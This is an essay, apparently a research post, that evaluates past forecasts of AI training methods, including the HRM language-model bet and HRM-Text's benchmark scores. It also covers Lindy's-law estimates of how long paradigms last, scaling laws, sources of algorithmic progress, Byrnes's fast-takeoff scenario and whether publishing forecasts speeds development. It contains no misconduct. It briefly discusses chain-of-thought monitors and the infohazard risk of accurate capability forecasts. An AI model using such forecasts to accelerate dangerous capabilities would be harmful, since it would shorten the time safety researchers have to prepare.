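Several readers thought 75% was far too high. One remarked that HRM's inventors would already have applied it to language if that were easy. Another compared HRM to AlphaZero, which mastered Go with perhaps 23 million parameters, to show that a small model can excel at one narrow task. A third asked how often promising new architectures had worked at scale and on other tasks. The writer replied that the claimed efficiency was so large that HRM could lose much of it and still be a new paradigm, but didn't give a base rate.

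A reader also set up a play-money betting market, Manifold's *Will a GPT-4 level efficient HRM based language model be released* (2025). To count, a model had to be based mainly on HRM, have fewer than 100 billion parameters, and beat GPT-4 on at least half of the benchmarks they shared. Traders put the chance at 12% early on and at 9% by October. The question was narrower than the essay's forecast, because a different architecture from the same line of research would not have counted. One reader also pointed out that such a low price is imprecise, because traders have to tie up a lot of play money to earn a little by pushing it lower.

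Within weeks, the organisation behind ARC-AGI examined HRM and found that an ordinary transformer did about as well in its place, and that most of the benefit came from the surrounding training process. The writer then conceded that the forecast had become less likely to come true, citing this result and GPT-5's strong performance, but still thought the line of research could produce surprises.

Taylor marked the forecast false in a review on 2 January 2026. The writer objected that the forecast still had a month to run. The writer also said that a system from the same line of research was probably the closest so far, but was unsure whether it would scale to GPT-4's level. The deadline passed with no sign of a model that met all four conditions.

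The strongest evidence that the forecast failed arrived in May. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, presented Sapient's own language model, which has a billion parameters. This was the development that the writer had described as the simplest way for the forecast to come true. Here are its scores beside those in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), in per cent except for GPT-4's DROP score, which is an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the right answer):

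| Benchmark | What it tests | HRM-Text | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 60.7 | 86.4 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 63.4 | 95.3 |
| ARC | School science questions | 81.9 | 96.3 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 72.4 | 87.5 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension with some arithmetic | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 84.5 | 92.0 |

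HRM-Text was ahead on one of the six benchmarks, more than three months after the deadline. The comparison with GPT-4 is approximate because the test conditions may differ, and OpenAI included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's pretraining. But such differences would not easily explain the wide gaps on MMLU and HellaSwag. Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B*, the description published with the model, says that the model is not a chat assistant, is weak at coding, and can handle at most 4,096 tokens at a time. The essay had predicted a model with effectively no token limit.

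The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The writer gets 0.75² ≈ 0.56 and the October market gets 0.09² ≈ 0.01, while a forecaster who always answered 50% would get 0.25. One result can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since events with a 75% chance fail to happen a quarter of the time, but this one does favour the readers who asked for a base rate.

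Still, the essay's advice to investigate these architectures directed readers to a line of work that made real progress. Sapient trained HRM-Text on 40 billion unique tokens for about $1,500, and Wang and colleagues report that it competes with open models two to seven times its size that used at least 96 times as much computation.

They might still have studied the wrong part of it. Ordinary pretraining scores a model on every token, but HRM-Text learns only from pairs of instructions and responses, and minimises −log P(response | instruction). The model can also use the whole instruction at once, whereas an ordinary LLM processes each token using only the ones before it. Wang and colleagues tested these changes one at a time with equal computation. A standard transformer scored 40.6 on MMLU. The new objective raised this to 47.7, full use of the instruction raised it to 53.2, and the HRM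 architecture, whose two modules are themselves transformers, raised it to 60.7. When they changed only the architecture, the score rose from 40.6 to 43.7. So the architecture that gave the forecast its name contributed about 3 of the 20 points when added alone and about 8 when added last. The rest came from changes that also work on a standard transformer.

### Markets, experts and older forecasts

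Pooling many people's forecasts should reduce the influence of one person's enthusiasm. In Manifold's market *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, traders bet on whether, by the end of 2026, an architecture meaningfully different from the usual transformer will match transformer-based LLMs at most tasks and clearly beat them in some important respect. In April 2026 the market stood at 27%. Some traders pointed to hybrids that replace most of a transformer's attention layers with another mechanism. The question covers any new architecture, so it makes sense that its probability was higher than the probability for HRM alone. This breadth also makes it less useful for preparation, because a "yes" would not identify the architecture beforehand.

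Experts more often forecast AI's effects than its training methods. In two forecasts from Taylor's collection, LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, predicts that by 2030 AI's share of American electricity use will rise from 1% to 7% and that the share of work hours done with AI will rise from 2% to 18%. Both forecasts could come true under almost any training method.

Past forecasts of inputs, such as spending and computation, have been more accurate than forecasts of how much methods would improve. In a discussion of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, a reader quoted Scott Alexander's assessment of Ajeya Cotra's and Tom Davidson's models of AI progress. Alexander found them close on how much developers would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. But they expected better algorithms to raise efficiency by 30% a year, and he puts the true figure at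 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow by a factor of about 3.7 (1.3⁵) at the first rate and 243 (3⁵) at the second. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about progress on a single image recognition task. She and Davidson had tried to estimate only the combined effect of new methods, not to predict what those methods would be.

Forecasts of technology in general have a longer record. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In a 2002 review of the list, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Richard Albright judged fewer than half of the forecasts correct and on time, but about 80% of those on computers and communications. That higher rate may not carry over to forecasts of AI methods, because many items on the list, such as the widespread use of computers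 in business, left open how the technology would work, as early predictions of television did.

### Which forecasts people remember

Here are the individual method forecasts together. "Warning" is the approximate time from the forecast to the method's appearance in leading models.

| Forecast | Detail | Probability | Outcome | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2016: reinforcement learning would train prosaic AGI | Family | "Most likely" | Partly right: it now follows pretraining on text | 6–8 years |
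| *What 2026 looks like*, 2021: developers would fine-tune pretrained models as chatbots | Recipe | None | Right | 1 year |
| *What 2026 looks like*, 2021: written reasoning, longer running and reinforcement learning | Recipe | None | Right, except for the training tasks | 3 years |
| Gallagher, 2024: people would mostly stop using Adam | One component | None | Partly right | Under 1 year |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: latent reasoning, and repeated amplification and distillation | Recipe | None | Due in March 2027 | Not yet known |
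| *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, 2025: a small model from the HRM line would match GPT-4 | Narrow family | About 75% | Wrong | None |

This table can't show how often forecasts succeed. People discuss Kokotajlo's essay today largely because so much of it came true. Suppose 100 people each publish a detailed story about the future of AI, and each has a 5% chance of getting it mostly right by luck. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Most people would later read only the stories that succeeded.

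Kokotajlo partly answered this before the results were in. He challenged anyone who criticised his accuracy to produce a story from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. That is a fair defence of his skill, and 100 is surely far too high an estimate of how many people wrote anything comparable that year. His account of how he reached each step also makes pure luck unlikely. But somebody deciding how far to trust the next such story needs to know how accurate these stories typically are, which can't be learned by comparing only the best ones.

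Admirers also tend to score forecasts generously. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says Kokotajlo "got it all right", then immediately admits several exceptions, including the date of American chip export controls and a wave of AI propaganda that never came. Alexander was helping to launch Kokotajlo's next forecast at the time. Kokotajlo judged his own work more strictly, at least on Diplomacy.

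Vague wording makes generous scoring easier. One reader of the HRM essay noticed that its conditions were easier to meet than they sounded. GPT-4 reportedly had about 1.8 trillion parameters, so a model with 180 billion would count as ten times smaller, and open models of about 70 billion already seemed roughly as good as the original GPT-4. The score therefore depended almost entirely on whether a model took "inspiration" from the right research, a word that a judge could interpret broadly enough to cover many systems. The Manifold market avoided most of this ambiguity by specifying the architecture, the maximum size and the benchmarks.

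People also forget the methods that nobody adopted. Readers of the essay mentioned half a dozen other architectures that had attracted excitement. The Kolmogorov–Arnold network, for example, was easy to build into transformers but, according to one reader, didn't improve them. Another reader thought that many of these architectures could compete with enough investment, but that companies saw no reason to take the risk while transformers kept improving. If that is right, a forecaster has to predict where companies will invest as well as which ideas are good.

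The record of past forecasts affects how much probability to leave for methods that nobody has described. Success can be measured as the share of successful methods that somebody had listed in advance, or as the share of listed methods that succeed. If forecasters list 20 candidates and developers adopt one of them, the list included the successful method, but a candidate picked at random from it had only a 5% chance of being adopted.

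For language models since 2020, the first rate, the share of successful methods that someone had described in advance, looks fairly high. People had at least outlined fine-tuned chatbots, reasoning in text and reinforcement learning on language models. This probably overstates how good the lists were, since it's easy to pick a successful method and then find someone who mentioned it earlier. The second rate, the share of listed methods that went on to succeed, is probably low. The HRM forecast shows the mistake of treating one promising candidate as likely to succeed because it was on the list.

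### How much detail the record supports

The successful forecasts suggest that people can predict, one to three years ahead, roughly how developers will extend a family of methods that already works. Kokotajlo did well by asking what developers could do next with large pretrained models, while testingthewaters did badly by predicting that a different architecture would catch up within six months. Two forecasts can't establish a rule, but a plausible reason for the difference is that extending a working method usually means solving a few known problems, whereas developers of a new architecture have to repeat years of improvements before it can compete.

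Forecasting that the current family will continue is easier still. The transformer appeared in 2017, and no other architecture has displaced it in the nine years since. If something hasn't happened in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession estimates its chance of happening in the next one as 1/(n + 2). Treating each year as a trial gives a chance of 1/11, or about 9%, that the transformer will be displaced in the coming year. This estimate is crude and probably too low, because we chose the transformer for having lasted. Someone who applied the rule to a typical architecture popular in 2010 would have been too confident that it would last.

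Forecasters disagree sharply about the longer term. In Taylor's collection, Bob McGrew, former head of research at OpenAI, expects no fundamental trends by 2035 beyond transformer language models, larger pretraining, reasoning and handling more kinds of data. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects another paradigm, probably in 5 to 25 years, though he says nobody knows when. Safety measures chosen now have to allow for both possibilities.

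Even good forecasts of training recipes have been unreliable on the details. Kokotajlo predicted the wrong training tasks, and in HRM-Text the objective mattered more than the architecture that had attracted attention. Nobody in this record predicted a full recipe. A safety researcher could reasonably have used Kokotajlo's 2021 essay to prepare for models that reason in text and learn by reinforcement, but those preparations would have needed to work regardless of which tasks the models were trained on.

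## What can be forecast when the method is unknown

Forecasters may be able to predict some things about the next training method without knowing what it is. New paradigms might arrive at a fairly steady rate. Performance might keep rising with computation along a curve already measured. A new paradigm might also start from about the level the old one reached, so that AI capabilities don't jump. If any of these patterns holds for every method, safety researchers can rely on it without knowing which method developers will choose.

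### How long a paradigm lasts

Laplace's rule gave a chance of about 9% that another architecture displaces the transformer within a year. Scott Alexander makes a similar calculation in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. He illustrates the law with a geyser in a companion essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. If you visit a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago, it is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour, because you would have had to arrive at the end of a very long wait. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, it is quite likely to erupt within the hour.

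The same reasoning gives a formula. Suppose we come across an approach at a random moment in its life, so that the fraction of its life already behind it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An approach that has lasted T years will last at least t more only if that fraction is T/(T + t) or less. Therefore

P(it lasts at least t more years) = T/(T + t).

This probability is one half when t equals T, so the median wait is T years, and there is a 25% chance that the approach ends within T/3 years. Alexander was writing in May 2026, nine years after the transformer appeared. He therefore expects an equally revolutionary advance in about nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the figures are 16 years and about five. He concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should give that paradigm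 a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years.

These numbers depend on which version of Lindy's law is used. Alexander states the law as a claim about averages, but his figures are medians. Under his formula the average wait is infinite, because a few approaches last enormously long. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about signs of alien technology, instead assumes that average remaining life is proportional to age. If that average equals the age T, the chance of lasting t more years is (T/(T + t))². The median wait for a successor to the transformer then falls from 9 years to 3.7, and the 25% point falls from 3 years to 1.4.

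The starting date matters even more, because every wait is proportional to T. Here is Alexander's formula with four landmarks from his list as starting points, counting to 2026:

| Clock starts at | T (years) | Chance of an equally big advance within 1 year | Within 3 years | 25% point (years) | Median wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 6% | 16% | 5.3 | 16 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 10% | 25% | 3 | 9 |
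| RLHF, 2022 | 4 | 20% | 43% | 1.3 | 4 |
| Chain-of-thought reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 33% | 60% | 0.7 | 2 |

The rows don't contradict each other, because each is about an advance as big as the one it counts from. A forecaster first has to decide how big a change matters, which depends on the safety measure. Reasoning training left the transformer in place, but it produced the chains of thought that monitors now read. Someone who builds such a monitor wants to know how long developers will keep training models to reason in readable text. That practice is about two years old, so the formula gives it an even chance of ending within two more. Someone whose safety measure works on any deep network can use the top row.

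The short clocks are also the least reliable. The formula assumes that 2026 is a random moment in the life of each approach, but people who list landmarks tend to include recent ones that later lists will drop. Alexander's list has nothing between 1967 and 2010, then four entries in 14 years. It leaves out the LSTM, a 1990s network that dominated language modelling until the transformer arrived, though progress may really have sped up as much as the list suggests.

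Sometimes the formula gives silly answers. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's use of the same rule. In 1993 the journal *Nature* was 123 years old, so the rule gave it a one-in-five chance of lasting another 492 years. Gott was 46, and the rule gave him a one-in-three chance of living past 139. We reject the second prediction because we know roughly how long people live, and such knowledge should outweigh the formula wherever we have it.

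Alexander reserves the law for cases of complete ignorance, and we aren't completely ignorant about AI. The number of researchers has grown very quickly and he expects AI systems to add to their work, so he treats his figures as upper bounds on the wait. But he also thinks leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving with scale. That would lengthen the wait, so his figures look more like rough central estimates than upper bounds.

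### Scaling laws belong to a method

A scaling law is an equation that relates a model's performance to the computation, data or parameters that went into it. A common form is

L = E + kC^(−α),

where L is the loss (how badly the model predicts the next token), C is the computation used in training, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. Researchers choose k and α to fit the results of many training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured α at 0.093 for small transformers. At that value, ten times as much computation removes about 19% of the avoidable loss, because 10^(−0.093) ≈ 0.81.

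*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) made these curves famous. It reported smooth trends over more than seven orders of magnitude and found that a transformer's depth and width hardly affected the loss for a given number of parameters. Developers could therefore use small models to predict fairly accurately how well much larger ones would do.

The same paper reports results for LSTMs, or long short-term memory networks, which read one token at a time and carry a running memory forward. On the same text, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones. A forecaster who had measured the LSTM curve perfectly in 2016 could have predicted how larger LSTMs would perform, but not how transformers would.

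How far a new method departs from the old curve depends on which number in the equation it changes. If the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match what the old one does with C, and both have the same exponent α, then f is constant. The new method might be twice as efficient at every level of compute, for example. If the new method has a larger exponent β, then f grows in proportion to C^(1 − α/β), so its advantage increases as developers use more compute.

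Changes of exponent may be rare. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, which have quite different internal structures, and found nearly identical learning curves. But both designs pass a running memory from token to token, so the result may only show that the exponent stays the same within a family of models. Liu and Gore (2026) make that claim about today's LLMs in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that general features of these models, such as how a transformer's layers average out each other's errors, determine the exponents, while the data and the details of the architecture affect only the coefficients. They also think better classes of model with different exponents may exist. This is a position paper, and other researchers may not accept its explanations, but its claim fits the measurements reasonably well.

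On this view, a forecaster can extend the current curve through many changes of recipe within a family but would need new measurements for a new family. Even within a family, these curves show only how well a model predicts text. RLHF and reinforcement learning on checkable problems change how a model uses its knowledge, and a pretraining loss curve doesn't show the effects of either.

### Many small steps or a few large ones

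Forecasters don't need to predict individual improvements if progress comes from hundreds of small ones, because their combined effect will be fairly regular. If progress comes from a few large improvements, there are too few past examples to estimate a reliable rate, and a smooth trend may end without warning.

Older evidence suggests that algorithms mostly improve in small steps. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a 2013 survey by Katja Grace that covered chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving program. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from better hardware, and they mostly came in increments that formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. Grace warned that her sample probably overstated progress, because people measure fields that are doing well.

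Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that language model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that developers needed 1/22,000 of the computation to reach the same performance. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of this gain by changing one component of a small transformer at a time, such as its optimiser or the way it encodes each token's position. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs, would give a 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM.

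Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes. Removing the improvements made since 2017 left the transformer's exponent almost unchanged, but the LSTM's exponent was clearly worse. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8-fold at a loss that small models can reach and 29-fold at a lower loss. Extending their curves to the computation that developers used in 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. They add a 3.7-fold gain from Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the 2020 paper, which had advised developers to spend extra computation mostly on bigger models. The correction was that data should grow just as fast as model size. With the smaller improvements included, the total gain is about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of it.

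Most of the apparent progress came from using more computation with two ideas that worked better at scale. The trend could have looked smooth even if nobody had discovered anything in between. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of increasingly large models that share a modern architecture. The series becomes about 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't improve after the first step when measured against an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who extends the trend measured against LSTMs may mistake a prediction of bigger budgets for a prediction of new methods.

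These figures rely heavily on extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the figure of 352 considerably. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have done better. The calculation stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Better data might explain the 6.5-fold gap that remains between this calculation and the earlier estimate.

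Recent evidence makes data a strong candidate. In September 2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported an experiment that combined a typical model design from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a typical public text collection from each year. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newer text improved efficiency 12-fold and the newer designs 3.7-fold. These models were small too, and small models may benefit most from carefully selected text. The paper also notes that many design changes are valuable because they keep training stable in much larger models, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure.

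Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have raised efficiency less than tenfold. To check whether his account is plausible, he looks at nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 for about $73 instead of $43,000. He guesses that this 600-fold saving is the product of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the hardware. He treats RLHF and reasoning training separately because their effects don't show up as efficiency gains.

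Reasoning training also depended on better data, since reinforcement learning needs a pretrained model that already succeeds some of the time. For this reason, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) describes the success of reinforcement learning on LLMs as largely a breakthrough in data. A forecaster could have watched for when pretrained models began to succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

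A change like the transformer may come without such gradual warning. Gundlach and colleagues point out that methods with better exponents can look modest in small tests, and that some could even do worse there. Small experiments are probably reliable for minor improvements but much less so for the rare changes that matter most. It would help to test each candidate at several sizes to see whether its advantage grows with scale.

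### Whether a new paradigm starts where LLMs stop

Alexander expects that a new paradigm would carry on where LLMs stop, partly because of history. He thinks past paradigms were useful because they let developers keep scaling after an old one stopped producing gains. If LLMs stall, he expects companies to spend a few months trying the alternatives that researchers have already proposed. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but he attributes most of that delay to scaling up, and the data centres now exist.

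*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* compares AI progress with the airspeed record. Propellers, turbojets and later engines each reached a limit, and each time a better technology raised the record further. The example also shows how such a trend can end. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody wanted to pay for the next technology, although AI companies have far more reason to pay.

An economic argument supports the same conclusion. The usual models of AI progress multiply the quality of algorithms by the amount of computation, so a sudden leap in algorithms produces an equal leap in capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only when there is enough computation to exploit them. A major discovery would then have limited effect until developers had built the hardware. The paper treats the evidence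 that past algorithmic progress favoured large scales as conclusive. That seems too strong, because the direct experiments used such small models, but the claim itself is plausible.

Alexander's point about data centres can also count against his prediction. If computation is already plentiful, a new method that uses it much more efficiently could start well above the level where LLMs stopped. His prediction therefore depends on companies noticing a new method and adopting it around the time it overtakes the old one.

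Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AGI safe, describes a case in which that would not happen. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that LLMs will never lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects someone to discover a learning algorithm that resembles the brain's. Training such a system from scratch to human level might take only about one gaming graphics card, and at least a thousand times less computation than developers were using on LLMs in 2022. Once such systems did anything clearly relevant to AGI, he thinks reaching superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, the upper end being two years' work for a team of 15. He reads the scenario *AI 2027* as requiring millions of person-years for the same step. He expects the step to take at most two calendar years, and possibly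 no time at all if a single training run covers it.

His main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and it evolved for life on the savannah, yet people have used it without modification to invent farming, computers and rockets. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that AI researchers haven't found. But the first version people build may be far less efficient than the brain, because inventors usually get something working before they optimise it. Byrnes replies that researchers will do most of this optimisation early, while the new systems still seem irrelevant.

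He explains the speed by comparing two ways of learning. LLMs become useful quickly because they imitate human text, but he thinks existing human knowledge limits how far imitation can take them. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, much as AlphaZero learned Go without human games. It would be useless for a long time, and by the time it could do serious intellectual work it would already have overcome most of the obstacles to superintelligence. After that, its developers could run it faster, make it larger and create many copies.

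One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have happened years earlier are rare in profitable technologies, but he offers a few examples, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Another objection is that developers could use speed, size and copying to make up for other weaknesses before their systems reach human level, which would spread the gains over a longer period. He answers that gradual progress needs a bottleneck that lets a system do impressive work but keeps it below superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't think of one. Data and computation have been such bottlenecks for LLMs, so his answer depends on the new paradigm needing little of either.

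Both sides can find some support in the research on algorithmic progress. Byrnes cites the separate LSTM and transformer curves as a reason to ignore existing scaling laws when thinking about the next paradigm, and that inference is sound. He also reads the work of Gundlach and colleagues as weak support for a sudden rise, because it suggests that people soon get close to the best efficiency an approach allows. But the transformer's advantage was modest in small models and grew with computation. The biggest change of method on record therefore favoured whoever had the most hardware, while Byrnes expects the next one to succeed on a single graphics card. One past case can't rule that out, but it makes Alexander's prediction the better starting point.

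The present lack of a serious rival to LLMs doesn't favour Alexander's view or Byrnes's. Alexander expects companies to neglect new paradigms until LLMs stall, and Byrnes expects the paradigm he predicts to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes dangerous. Sapient went from puzzles to a language model weaker than GPT-4 in less than a year, which is the kind of gradual improvement Alexander would predict. But HRM-Text still learns by imitating text, so it isn't the kind of system Byrnes has in mind.

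LLM capabilities are a better test of Byrnes's argument that AGI requires a different algorithm. He doubts that any LLM will ever found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of revenue a year with no human help. If one did, his argument would be much weaker. A brain-like system might still appear later, but people would probably have very capable LLMs to help them deal with it.

Researchers could also track systems that learn without imitating people. If these systems acquire language and other useful skills slowly, and each improvement takes more computation and many researchers, then the estimate of 30 person-years is far too low. Byrnes would be right if a system that can't hold a conversation in January outperforms human experts by the summer on a handful of graphics cards. That result would settle the dispute, but it would come too late to be of much use as a warning.

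## Whether a correct forecast would speed up development

Steven Byrnes thinks that one undiscovered learning algorithm would let people train a human-level AI on roughly a single graphics card, and that superintelligence would follow soon after. If he is right, anyone who correctly described that algorithm in public would help people build superintelligence. More generally, a good forecast of a training method might speed up development of the systems that safety researchers want more time to prepare for.

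### The argument in four premises

The argument for keeping quiet has four premises:

1. A forecast detailed enough to guide safety work is also detailed enough to guide developers.
2. The forecast gives developers something they lacked.
3. Developers would believe it and act on it.
4. Little work remains between the forecast and a dangerous system.

If all four are true, publishing a useful forecast costs safety researchers some of the time they wanted the forecast for.

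In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, Byrnes writes that when other safety researchers ask how he expects people to build AGI, he won't discuss some parts of the subject because all his opinions on them are "either wrong or infohazards". An infohazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. A wrong opinion won't help the person asking, and a correct one might bring AGI sooner and leave less time for safety research.

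The other researcher protests that an answer would help them do good safety work. Byrnes replies that they are trying to do "endgame safety" too early, meaning the safety work that people can only do once they are experimenting with powerful AGI algorithms, or are just about to. Somebody will publish the missing fact sooner or later, and the researcher can use it then. In the meantime, they can work on problems that don't depend on it, or plan for each possible answer.

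Byrnes's dilemma leaves out opinions that are correct and harmless. A correct opinion may be harmless because it is too general to build anything from, because developers have already reached it, or because they hear it and don't believe it. The first three premises have to rule out these possibilities.

If a forecast has no effect when it is wrong, uncertainty about it reduces its expected harm and expected benefit by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is larger. For example, a forecast with a 20% chance of being right has 20% of the expected harm and 20% of the expected benefit of one known to be correct. In practice, wrong forecasts do have effects, because safety researchers may prepare for a system nobody builds and developers may waste time trying to build it.

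### What safety researchers need to know

Byrnes's own research is a good counterexample to the first premise. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, he publishes a forecast of a family of methods and bases safety work on it. He argues that the brain uses a form of model-based reinforcement learning that AI researchers haven't invented yet. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns how its world works and uses that knowledge to plan for reward. Byrnes argues for his forecast from neuroscience in six of the 15 posts and applies it to AGI safety in the last eight.

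He separates the brain's large-scale learning algorithms, such as those in the cortex, from the reward function, which he places mainly around the hypothalamus and brainstem. The reward function makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. Researchers can study which rewards would lead such a system to care about people even if they don't know exactly how the cortex learns, but a developer would need to know that to build the system.

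Sometimes safety researchers need a finer detail that is of little use to developers. DeepSeek rewarded its model for keeping to one language, based on the proportion of words in the chain of thought that belonged to the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this made the reasoning easier to read but slightly worsened the model's performance. If someone had predicted this reward in 2023, safety researchers would have learned that future chains of thought might stay readable, and the prediction would not have helped developers improve performance.

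The first premise is more convincing for experiments. To test a monitor on models with latent reasoning, researchers need such a model, so someone has to give them a working recipe, which developers could also use. Safety analysis often requires knowing only the family of methods.

### Ideas, computation and experiments

A guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, distinguishes between giving people a dangerous idea they didn't have and giving them the details they need to carry out an idea they already had. A forecast of a family of training methods can only give developers the idea. In MacIntyre's example of the wheel, the idea is almost the whole invention, but developers with an idea for a training method still have to find settings that work and pay for the computation.

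The main ideas behind reasoning models were public well before anyone got them to work at scale. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* traces the trick of asking a model to "think step by step" to a paper from May 2022. *o1 a technical primer* cites 2022 work on training models on their own successful attempts and 2023 work on rewarding individual steps of reasoning. Kokotajlo published a rough version of the recipe in 2021. OpenAI would probably have learned nothing new from a 2023 forecast that combined these ideas.

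Computing power was harder to get. DeepSeek had just built one of the best reasoning models in the world, but according to International Intrigue's *Did China just dethrone OpenAI*, its chief executive told China's premier that American restrictions on chip exports were still a bottleneck. Studies of algorithmic progress also suggest that the largest improvements depended on scale.

A correct forecast can save developers from wasting computation on methods that don't work. Suppose there are ten candidate recipes, only one works, and each costs $5 million to test. A developer who tests them in random order will run 5.5 tests on average to find the right one, costing $27.5 million. A developer who trusts a correct forecast will spend $5 million. A shortage of computation therefore doesn't make forecasts harmless, because it makes experiments more expensive and a good forecast more valuable.

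Byrnes has a stronger case for the second premise because he expects the next paradigm to need very little computation. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that progress towards AGI depends on researchers who play with toy models and post their results online. If so, a good idea would be very valuable to them, and little else would hold them back. Someone who expects developers to reach AGI by scaling up LLMs has less reason to worry about forecasts.

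### What rivals learned from o1

OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), attributes the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, and reports that the model improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam for very strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%.

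OpenAI did not publish the algorithm or the training problems. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users, partly for competitive advantage, and showed them summaries instead.

Rivals still caught up quickly. On 20 November, 69 days after the release, DeepSeek launched a preview of its own reasoning model and claimed that it matched o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks (DeepSeek, 2024). A second Chinese company, Moonshot, released a mathematical reasoning model the same month and a visual one in December. In January it released Kimi k1.5, which a report on Longport, an investment platform, described as having fully caught up with o1. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek released the finished R1 (Shibu, 2025, *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*).

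Outsiders were still unsure how OpenAI had trained o1. *o1 a technical primer* considers four possibilities:

- OpenAI generated many attempts at each problem and trained the model on the successful ones.
- It used a second model to reward each step of the reasoning.
- It searched through a tree of possible next steps and trained the model on what the search found.
- It joined failed attempts to successful ones so that the model learned to correct itself.

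According to the primer, Rush, a researcher whose talk it follows, favoured rewards for individual steps. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero more simply, by rewarding correct final answers. Its researchers had tried step rewards and tree search and had given up on both. Moonshot needed neither for Kimi k1.5. The primer correctly predicted that open-source developers would catch up, and it was also right about the reason, that there were only a few ingredients and a limited number of ways to combine them.

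In this case a demonstration, rather than a forecast, sped up development. Someone who read Kokotajlo's essay in 2021 could think that reasoning in text might work well one day, but anyone who used o1 could see that it already did, and OpenAI's graphs suggested that more computation would improve it. International Intrigue reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said copying is "(relatively) easy". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the speed of his rivals supports his claim.

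An investment decision shows why a demonstration has so much more influence than a forecast. Suppose a company would have to spend $50 million to develop a method, and would earn $150 million if it worked. If the company thinks the method has a 20% chance of working, it expects to earn $30 million and doesn't invest. A respected forecaster might raise the company's estimate to 30%, but the expected earnings would be $45 million, still less than the cost. After a rival demonstrates the method, the estimate might be 95%, so the company would expect to earn $142.5 million and would invest. The decision changes when the estimated chance reaches one in three, so a forecast would matter a lot to a company that was already close to that point.

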